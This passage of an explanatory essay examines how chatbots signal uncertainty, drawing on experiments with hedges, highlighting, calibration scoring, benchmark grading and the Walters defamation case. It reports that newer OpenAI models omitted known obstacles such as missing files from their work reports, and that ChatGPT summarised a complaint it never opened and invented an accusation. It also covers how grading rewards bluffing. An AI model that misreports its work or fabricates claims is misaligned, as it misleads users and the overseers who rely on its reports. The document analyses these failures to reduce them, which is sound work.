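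A landlord who thinks only of their own time will skip the call the disclaimer recommends, however clear the recommendation is. A court might still expect a reasonable reader to consider the applicant's losses too.

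## What happens when the warning is about the particular claim

A claim-level warning can tell readers which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a reader has time to check 20. A general warning doesn't help the reader choose, so 20 random checks find two errors on average. Now suppose that the system flags 20 answers as doubtful. The flagged answers are right 58% of the time, and the other 80 are right 98% of the time. The flagged answers then contain 8.4 of the 10 errors, so a reader who checks only those finds about four times as many errors with the same effort. (This assumes that a check always reveals the error.)

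Flags also change how much has to be at stake before checking is worth the trouble. For a check that takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors, the previous section's rule gives these thresholds:

| Answer | Chance that it is wrong | A check pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer, with only a general warning | 10% | 25 minutes |
| Flagged | 42% | 6 minutes |
| Not flagged | 2% | about 2 hours |

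Most flagged answers are still right. A reader who rejects them all without checking avoids 8.4 false answers but loses 11.6 true ones. That would be worthwhile for accusations of crime but not for recipes.

The example depends on two optimistic assumptions, that the system is good at picking out its own errors and that the reader acts on the flags. Researchers have tested several kinds of signal, and the results depend heavily on what the signal is attached to and whether the reader can act on it.

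### Hedges in the answer itself

The simplest signal is a phrase such as "I'm not sure". *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases on 404 US adults, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group answered without AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong.

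For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

The table shows how often participants' own final answers were correct:

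| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same questions) | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

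Both kinds of hedge made people reject more wrong answers. They also made people reject some right ones, particularly when the hedge was impersonal. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw a hedge still did worse than people who had no AI.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better. People who saw them gave correct answers 72.8% of the time overall, significantly more than the 63.9% for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal group's 67.9% was not a significant improvement. But the difference in accuracy between the two hedging groups wasn't significant either, and in the table, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answers that included it. The first-person group did better overall partly because they were also more suspicious of wrong answers without a hedge (43.6% correct, against 33.0% for people who never saw one). Reading "I'm not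 sure" on every other answer may have worked as a warning about the whole system.

By a rough estimate from these figures, people would still have accepted about half of the wrong answers even if hedges had appeared on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. This assumes that people would have reacted to the hedges as they did here. They might take hedges more seriously once they learned that hedges were reliable, but this experiment couldn't test that.

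The evidence on whether hedges lead people to check answers is mixed. After a first-person hedge, participants more often reported doing their own internet search (34%, compared with 23% for answers without a hedge), but the researchers recorded no significant increase in clicks on the links in the answer. Some participants seem to have counted glancing at the list of links as reading them. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

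Readers also have to take the hedge to be about this particular answer. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought the hedge was there to avoid liability or because of a rule about medical advice. A reader who takes "I'm not sure" for legal boilerplate will treat it like the general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

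Companies may prefer confident answers to first-person hedges, the more effective wording, because people who saw those hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones). That was a reasonable reaction to an AI that was wrong half the time.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A hedge placed at random can make readers more cautious, but it can help them tell true answers from false ones only if it appears more often on the false ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, investigated whether the model's own confidence could be used to choose the wording. These are the same experiments, with 301 people, in which longer explanations made answers more convincing.

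A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, and the researchers used this as a measure of the model's confidence. They took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and calculated how often the model was more confident in the right one. Random guessing would score 50%. The three models scored between 75% and 78%. People who read the models' normal explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right scored only 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about errors that their text didn't convey.

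These scores make the 100-answer example more realistic. The next table assumes that readers' impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves, as in the formula for d′, and that the reader checks the 20 answers that seem most doubtful:

| How the reader chooses 20 answers to check | Errors among the 20 | Errors among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 8 |
| By their own impression of the model's explanation | about 3 | about 7 |
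| By the model's confidence | about 5 | about 5 |
| By the flags in the example | 8.4 | 1.6 |

A reader who relies on their own impression does hardly better than chance at finding errors. With the model's confidence to guide them, they would find about five errors, a large improvement, but would miss about five more among the answers they didn't check. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the scores may differ for newer models and everyday questions.

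The researchers then tested whether wording could convey this information. They had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed them to 179 people. The wording strongly affected people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right. To simulate a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two matched. In those ratings, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the normal explanations, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy.

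This is good evidence that people understand hedges, but weaker evidence about a real product, because no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative. Participants saw "I am sure" on answers for which the model's confidence was low, which may have taught them to give the wording less weight.

Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people find the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' own answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. This matters less for someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused, because readers can stop believing the accusation without knowing what really happened.

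### Highlighting the doubtful part

A hedge at the start of a long answer leaves readers to work out which part is doubtful. *U-Lens (2026)*, a review of research on expressing uncertainty, lists how much text a signal covers as one of the main design choices, along with the signal's strength, timing and prominence. Highlighting is the most precise option because it can mark a single word or number.

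Warning people about the particular claim worked very well in a shopping experiment. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to compare pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. They set up the last of the three comparisons so that the tool's first reply was likely to contain a wrong measurement. One group saw plain text, a second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green.

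On the comparison with the error, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting and 58% of those with red and green. The highlighting worked because it prompted people to search again. Among those who had asked the tool for the whole comparison at once, 2 of the 19 people with plain text made a useful follow-up search on either of the last two comparisons. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the comparison without an error and 15 of 31 on the one with it. People therefore checked more mainly when there was an error to find, a pattern that a general warning can't produce.

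However, the experiment was unusually favourable to highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the difficult comparison. The error was likely to appear in red, the correct measurements mostly weren't highlighted, and anyone who searched again was likely to get the right figure. The results show that people can make good use of an accurate flag when checking takes seconds, but not how they would react to false alarms or to errors the system failed to highlight. About half of the people who had asked for the whole comparison still made no useful follow-up search after the error.

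Highlighting did much less in the experiment with LSAT questions and jars of jellybeans. Bo and colleagues gave 98 people advice in which dark red marked words that GPT-4o had assigned a low probability and pink marked less doubtful ones. Their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of people who saw plain advice. On the logic questions, only the general disclaimer significantly improved how well people chose between their own answer and the advice.

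The difference probably comes from what the highlighting marked. A word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the statement is true. When "big" and "large" would both be correct, a model may give each a low probability. In the car experiment, the highlighted numbers determined the answer, and people could look them up again. In the logic experiment, the highlighted words were scattered through an argument that people could only reread.

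A more recent experiment is also discouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted Kim's medical experiment to compare three displays of uncertainty. The researchers divided 192 people into four equal groups and gave everyone the same eight answers by GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw each word shaded according to its probability.

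| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI significantly more often overall, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. People may have been reassured because most of the words were unshaded, or because the shading made the system seem transparent about its uncertainty.

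People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less (25% against 34%). One participant didn't verify the answers because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge an answer without looking elsewhere. The search rates give this some support. People with the diagram did a web search for 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, while the difference wasn't significant for people without it. But the answers people gave with the diagram were no more accurate, so either searching more selectively didn't make up for searching less, or the searches didn't help.

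With 48 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't include a hedge in words, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result for "I'm not sure". Its main lesson is about the quality of the signal, because the researchers deliberately used typical methods of estimating uncertainty without selecting for accurate ones, and such methods often give wrong answers a high confidence score.

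### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source isn't a warning, but it can expose a false claim if the source contradicts it. In the experiment with the fictional AI called Theta, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people right and wrong answers with and without links. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta:

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
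| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Hardly any other signal in this section did both. The benefit was smaller when Theta also gave an explanation, as chatbots usually do.

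Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people open links. Even people who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer, although the links were real and the pages mostly accurate.

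Links can also reassure readers who don't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though most of those answers were wrong. Several participants wrote that just having sources made a response more credible. Irrelevant links could therefore make a chatbot's false accusation more convincing if few readers open them.

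Contradictions are a more direct sign of an error because readers can spot them without looking anything up. When Theta's explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7% of people accepted the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. That would help the many people who missed them, but it would not catch a false claim that is consistent, as an invented lawsuit can be.

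### Describing where a system tends to fail

A warning can also be more specific than "ChatGPT can make mistakes" without judging each answer separately. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. They tested these descriptions with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them recognise the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

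A similar notice might state how often a chatbot is wrong about court cases involving people who aren't famous. Unlike a general warning, the notice would give readers an error rate to use when judging an accusation.

The approach requires the company to know where its product fails, which is easier for a program that sorts pictures of birds than for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Readers also have to notice that their question belongs to the risky category, although a chatbot could help by showing the description only for questions in that category.

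### Naming the mistake

The most specific warning explains what is wrong with the answer. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) compared such tailored warnings with no warning and with ChatGPT's standard notice, using a quiz of 18 multiple-choice questions about US history. All three groups saw the same AI responses. Some were correct, some had subtle errors or biased wording, and some had serious errors.

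| Responses | No warning | Standard notice | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Subtly wrong | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Seriously wrong | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The rise from 56% to 81% is based on only 18 participants. The percentages fit six people per group answering six questions of each type, which would mean 20 correct answers out of 36 without a warning, 25 with the standard notice and 29 with a tailored one. About half of the improvement therefore came with the standard notice, and the tailored warnings added four correct answers, a difference that one unusually knowledgeable participant could account for.

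Zhu and colleagues report a significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.006), but that test doesn't establish that tailored warnings beat the standard notice. Oddly, all three groups did worse on serious errors than on subtle ones, even though the researchers had meant the serious errors to be easy to detect. The questions with serious errors may have been harder. The study was a pilot, and its figures justify a larger experiment but aren't a measure of how well tailored warnings work.

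One participant asked why the system didn't give the right answer if it had enough information to warn them. Researchers who plant an error can describe it exactly, but a chatbot that could describe its own error that precisely should usually correct the answer instead. Warnings are most useful when a system can detect that an answer is doubtful but can't determine the correct one.

Experiments on fact-checkers' labels for news posts provide much stronger evidence that marking a particular claim as false reduces belief in it. *Fact-checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% on average, and by about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

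A chatbot's flag will probably reduce belief less than a fact-checker's label does. The label means that a person investigated the claim and found it false, while the flag is usually an estimate, by the same system that made the mistake, that the claim may be false. Fact-checkers also choose claims that many people have seen, so nobody is likely to investigate an accusation that a chatbot shows to a single user. Gemini's button for checking statements against web results is closer to a fact-check, but the user has to press it. If a professional's label removes only about a quarter of the belief in a false headline, a tentative flag from a chatbot probably won't persuade most readers to dismiss an accusation.

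### When a false answer has no flag

If a chatbot usually flags doubtful claims, a reader can reasonably infer that an unflagged claim is more likely to be true. In the 100-answer example that inference is correct, since only 2% of the unflagged answers are wrong. But it also makes the remaining errors more convincing. Researchers who study news labels call this the implied truth effect.

A warning about a particular claim can have a large effect when the claim is an accusation. In the embezzlement example from the *Walters* discussion, the chatbot's answer raised the reader's estimate from 0.1% to 33%. Suppose the chatbot also flags answers that may be wrong, and the reader knows how accurate the flags are. The flags in the 100-answer example mark 84% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones. Flags based on model confidence, at the level Steyvers's team measured, would mark about half of wrong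 answers and one in six right ones.

| Flagging system | Accusation has a flag | Accusation has no flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% |
| As accurate as model confidence | 14% | 46% |
| As accurate as in the 100-answer example | 7% | 73% |

With better flags, fewer false accusations would go unflagged, but each of those would hurt the person it names more, because readers would have better reason to believe it. Even with a flag, the reader would still give the accusation a 7% probability, about 70 times what it was before they asked the chatbot.

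The evidence on whether real users react this way is limited. In the experiment with medical questions, people in the impersonal group accepted unhedged wrong answers about as often as people who never saw hedges (67% in both cases), so the hedges on other answers don't seem to have reassured them. One participant did describe the reaction, writing of the AI's confident answers that "I assumed he was correct most of the time". In the experiment with shaded words, people agreed more with both wrong and right answers, which fits false reassurance but has other explanations. Both experiments lasted about 20 minutes, and someone who uses the same chatbot for months has much more time to learn to trust answers without a flag.

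The risk is greatest if the flags are accurate on everyday subjects but poor on private individuals, because users may trust unflagged answers equally on both. A model can assign high confidence to a false claim about an obscure person, for example because it has mixed up two people with the same name, and then no flag would appear. An average score for the flags wouldn't reveal this, so a company would have to test the flags separately on claims about private individuals.

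Readers who already check answers carefully have the most to lose from flags. In the 100-answer example, someone who used to check everything and now checks only the flagged answers saves 80 checks but misses 1.6 errors they would have caught. Someone who never checked anything and starts checking the flagged answers catches 8.4 errors. Since most people check few answers, informative flags would probably prevent more false beliefs than they cause, though they wouldn't help someone falsely accused in an unflagged answer.

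## How an assistant should state its uncertainty

Flags and highlights mark doubts about an answer that the model has already written. An assistant that writes a better answer has less need of them. For whoever trains, instructs or audits an assistant, the experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Split the answer into separate claims and estimate how likely each is to be true. "The complaint accuses the treasurer, John Smith, of embezzlement" contains at least three: who the defendant is, what job he has and what the complaint alleges.
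2. Leave out claims that have no support, even if that makes the answer very short.
3. Put any doubt in the sentence that makes the doubtful claim, and give the reason, as in "The hearing may have been on 3 May or 4 May, because the two reports differ."
4. State what the assistant did not do, as in "I could not open the file."
5. Name a document or person that could settle the question.
6. Leave the remaining claims unhedged.

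An assistant should not hedge every answer, because people would probably reject some correct answers along with the wrong ones. This happened when researchers added "I'm not sure" to medical answers at random.

An assistant can admit that a file didn't open without estimating its confidence. The software usually records the failure, so an auditor can check the answer against that record. For most of the other steps, the developer needs a way to tell which claims are likely to be wrong.

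### Three ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains that multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage. If a model gives "October" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "12" a probability of 0.25, "October 12" has a probability of 0.1. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the token probabilities anyway. But the result applies to only one wording, and other wordings of the same answer, such as "12 October" or "in mid-October", would take a share of the probability. The method works best when the possible answers are few and fixed, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test.

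Another method is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations and count how often the same claim appears. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The different dates make it obvious that the model was guessing, which a user who saw only one answer could miss.

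For a longer answer, the developer has to compare the claims one by one. If ten summaries of the same document name ten different defendants, the assistant shouldn't name any of them. Frederick Riehl and Mark Walters did a rough version of this test when they re-entered Riehl's prompts the next day and couldn't reproduce the accusation. Repeating a question within one conversation is a much weaker test, because the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues from. ChatGPT's later answers to Riehl, for example, elaborated on the same invented story.

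Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree also can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, so all ten answers were too high.

The developer can also have the model state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. Stated confidence is the only one of these measures that a reader normally sees, but the model generates "I'm 90% sure" in the same way as the rest of its text, and the figure may not match the token probabilities or the facts. Another option for developers is to examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of accuracy in such activations.

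### How to score calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. To score an assistant's calibration, an auditor groups many of its claims by stated confidence and checks what share of each group is true.

Suppose that three assistants each make 100 claims, of which 70 are true:

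| Assistant | Stated confidence and true claims | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% on 60 claims (48 true), 60% on 40 claims (22 true) | 8 points | 0.202 |
| Same figure every time | 70% on 100 claims (70 true) | 0 | 0.210 |
| Good at sorting | 85% on 80 claims (68 true), 10% on 20 claims (2 true) | 0 | 0.120 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true. The overconfident assistant's stated confidence is 10 percentage points too high on 60 claims and 5 points too high on 40, so its calibration error is 8 points.

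The assistant that always states 70% has no calibration error, but its figure doesn't help readers decide what to check because, like the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", it is the same for every claim. The weakness shows up in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and this assistant has the worst one, slightly behind the overconfident assistant. An auditor who sees only a calibration error should ask for the Brier score too.

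The evidence on actual models is not very reassuring. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they want. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. Models taking *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions released in 2025, must state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The first models to take it were usually highly confident in their wrong answers. The organisers had kept only questions that leading models failed, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is a good reason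 to test a model's stated percentages before showing them to users.

Good calibration doesn't prevent false answers either. A model that gives all 365 birthdays the same probability is well calibrated about a stranger's birthday, but nearly every date it writes will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala showed that models which predict text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper gives a rough minimum for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Private individuals' birthdays are the most likely to appear once or never.

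This limit applies to models that must always answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a list of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. It would also be a poor chatbot, so the practical questions are how often a model should say "I don't know" and whether developers' tests reward it for doing so.

### How grading rewards bluffing

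Kalai and colleagues examined ten standard tests, or benchmarks, and found that nine give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Suppose two versions of a model take a 100-question test. Both can reliably answer 70 of the questions. On the other 30, their best guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right.

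| | One point per right answer | Same, minus three points per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "I don't know" to the 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Guesses on all 30 | 73 | −8 |

A developer who picks the version with the higher score on the ordinary test will pick the one that guesses when it doesn't know, even though it gave 27 false answers to gain three points. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate test for hallucinations does little to change this as long as the most prominent tests all reward guessing.

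They propose changing those tests instead. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, and would state the penalty for a wrong answer. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3 and at 90% it is 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, including the Indian JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

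Stating the threshold also lets auditors put the same questions to a model at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether it answers fewer of them as the penalty for wrong answers rises. If it answers just as many, and its errors don't fall, it isn't using whatever information it has about its own reliability.

The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies between problems, applications and users. That is a fair objection to a universal scale, but a developer doesn't need one to train an assistant to be more careful about accusations than about film dates. At a threshold of 99%, one false accusation would cancel out 99 correct answers. Setting thresholds by harm would also take account of people outside the conversation. A landlord may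 not think a claim about an applicant is worth half an hour of checking, but a developer can make the assistant less likely to write the claim.

The argument about grading proves that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but it doesn't measure how much of the bluffing in real chatbots comes from the tests. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and in Kim's medical experiment people were less willing to keep using an AI that wrote "I'm not sure". If people also rate confident answers higher, fixing the tests would remove only part of the incentive to bluff.

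### What developers ask for and what their models do

OpenAI listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the first version of its Model Spec, a 2024 document describing how it wants its models to behave. It ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An ordinary benchmark gives one point for either kind of right answer and nothing for the other three outcomes, so a model trained to do well on such tests gets no credit for some of the distinctions OpenAI wants it to make.

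The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) lists "expressing uncertainty" as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with giving users what they need to make "their own informed decisions". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also counts it as deception if Claude deliberately creates a false impression with technically true statements or selective framing.

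These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's spec "a north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

A more recent result shows that models can fail at the simplest part of the procedure, reporting what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

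Better calibration would not fix this problem, because the missing file was a known fact that the model's reports left out, and no estimate of probability was involved. "More likely" only compares the new models with the old one, so the omissions could still be rare. But a user who receives a finished-looking report can't tell that a file was missing, and a general notice won't help them work out which report to distrust.

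OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. So people who deploy a model can improve its reporting without waiting for a new model.

OpenAI's headings suggest that it regards such omissions as more than ordinary mistakes. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, put a test named "Broken Search Tool" in a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

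### Three versions of the *Walters* summary

Riehl asked ChatGPT about a complaint behind a link that it could not open. The table shows three ways to answer that request, in wording made up for this comparison:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Assertion under a standing notice | "The complaint accuses Mark Walters, the foundation's treasurer, of embezzling its funds." Below the text box: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." |
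| Hedged throughout | "It appears that the complaint may accuse Mark Walters, who was possibly the foundation's treasurer, of what could be embezzlement. Some of this may be inaccurate." |
| Plain statement | "I could not open the link, so I don't know whom the complaint names or what it alleges. If you paste the text here, I can summarise it. The court can also confirm who the parties are." |

The assertion leads a reader to believe that the assistant read a complaint accusing Walters. The notice may reduce the reader's confidence a little, but in the earlier arithmetic example, even a warning that halved the weight of such an answer left a 20% probability that the accusation existed.

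The hedged version may not do much better, although it sounds more honest. If the assistant always writes like this, its hedges contain no more information than the notice. Hedging only doubtful claims would give the reader a reason to lower the estimate further, but even the very accurate flags in the earlier example left it at 7%. The hedges also suggest the wrong kind of doubt, because a reader would probably take "the complaint may accuse" to mean that the document is unclear or that the assistant isn't sure how to interpret it, and would still assume that the assistant had read it. Much like Volokh's rumour, the hedged version links a named man to a crime and adds that this might not be true.

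The plain statement doesn't change the reader's opinion of Walters, because it doesn't name him. It also explains what went wrong and suggests pasting in sections of the real complaint, which had already worked for Riehl.

An assistant with only part of the document could state confidently what is in that part and say plainly what it had not seen. If Riehl had pasted only the first page, the assistant should have said without hedging that the foundation was suing Robert Ferguson, since hedging his name would only have made a correct answer less useful. It should then have added that it had not seen the specific allegations on the later pages.

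ChatGPT first gave something close to the plain statement, and produced the false summary only when Riehl entered the link again. An auditor who asked only once would therefore have seen an honest answer and passed the system that produced the false claims about Walters. Auditors should repeat the request, and perhaps insist that the assistant can open the file. If it gives a false answer, they should continue for several turns to see whether it withdraws the claim or adds details.

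### Is a true notice enough for honesty?

The disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is true, and a company can argue that users who read it know the answers may be wrong, and that the confident tone is only a style. Encyclopedias also use plain declarative sentences, and few people call them dishonest for putting a general disclaimer on another page.

The comparison works only if the encyclopedia has a basis for what it prints. Readers take a plain sentence there to mean that someone found the fact somewhere, and they take the disclaimer to mean that this person may have got it wrong. Similarly, someone who writes "the complaint accuses" implies that they have seen the complaint. The notice under Riehl's text box warned of inaccurate information, which a reader would expect from a hasty summary, but it gave him no reason to suspect that the summary wasn't based on any document. A true notice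 can therefore appear under an answer that misleads people about something the notice doesn't cover.

Companies can reply, with good reason, that no model can mark every error. Comparing DeepSeek-V3's answers wouldn't have revealed its miscount, and a model that has mixed up two people with the same name may be confident in the result. The company then has no warning sign to pass on, so a general notice is all it can honestly add. The notice matters more if the assistant flags some of its doubts, because readers may otherwise assume that every unflagged claim is safe.

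This is a good argument for keeping the notice, but it covers only errors the system cannot detect. It doesn't excuse an assistant for summarising a file it failed to open, or for stating a date as fact when it would have given a different date on each of three attempts. Similarly, a surgeon who warns patients that operations sometimes go wrong would still be dishonest to report the result of a scan that nobody carried out.

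A company might also object that cautious answers are less useful, because leaving out doubtful claims means losing some true ones. How many are lost depends on how good the assistant's confidence estimates are. In the calibration table, if the assistant that sorts its claims well drops the 20 it is least certain of, it avoids 18 false claims and loses two true ones. If the overconfident assistant drops its 40 least certain claims, it also avoids 18 false ones but loses 22 true ones. Losing that many true claims may not be worthwhile for a recipe, but it could be for accusations of crime. A company that finds the loss too large has a reason to improve the estimates.

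### Changing the answer instead of the label

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested an instruction to the model, whereas most of the experiments on disclaimers tested a message to the reader. They asked US adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a chatbot told to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

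The first three studies all used GPT-4o. In the third, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
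| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The instruction reduced the chatbot's ability to spread conspiracy beliefs by about 60% and had no significant effect on its ability to reduce them. Few general warnings have separated true from false nearly as well. Part of the effect came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but failed to, often because it set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

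The researchers recruited each study's participants separately, so the comparison between the standard version and the accurate one isn't randomised. They also didn't give anyone a general warning, so the results can't directly show how much better the instruction works than a disclaimer. But they do support changing the answer. As Costello and colleagues put it, people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation", and an instruction to the model doesn't require them to.

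It is less certain that the instruction to be accurate would have helped Walters. The chatbot in these studies was told to persuade people, and it evidently had enough information about familiar conspiracy theories to avoid many of its false claims once the researchers told it to. A model trained on almost no text about a private individual may lack such information, and telling it to be accurate can't supply the missing facts. It would have to leave out the unsupported claim.

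Accurate claims can also mislead when an assistant selects them for effect. Arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking each claim separately would miss this, so an auditor should also consider what the whole answer implies. For example, a chatbot could correctly tell a landlord that an applicant has had three addresses in two years, and leave the landlord suspecting an eviction that never happened.

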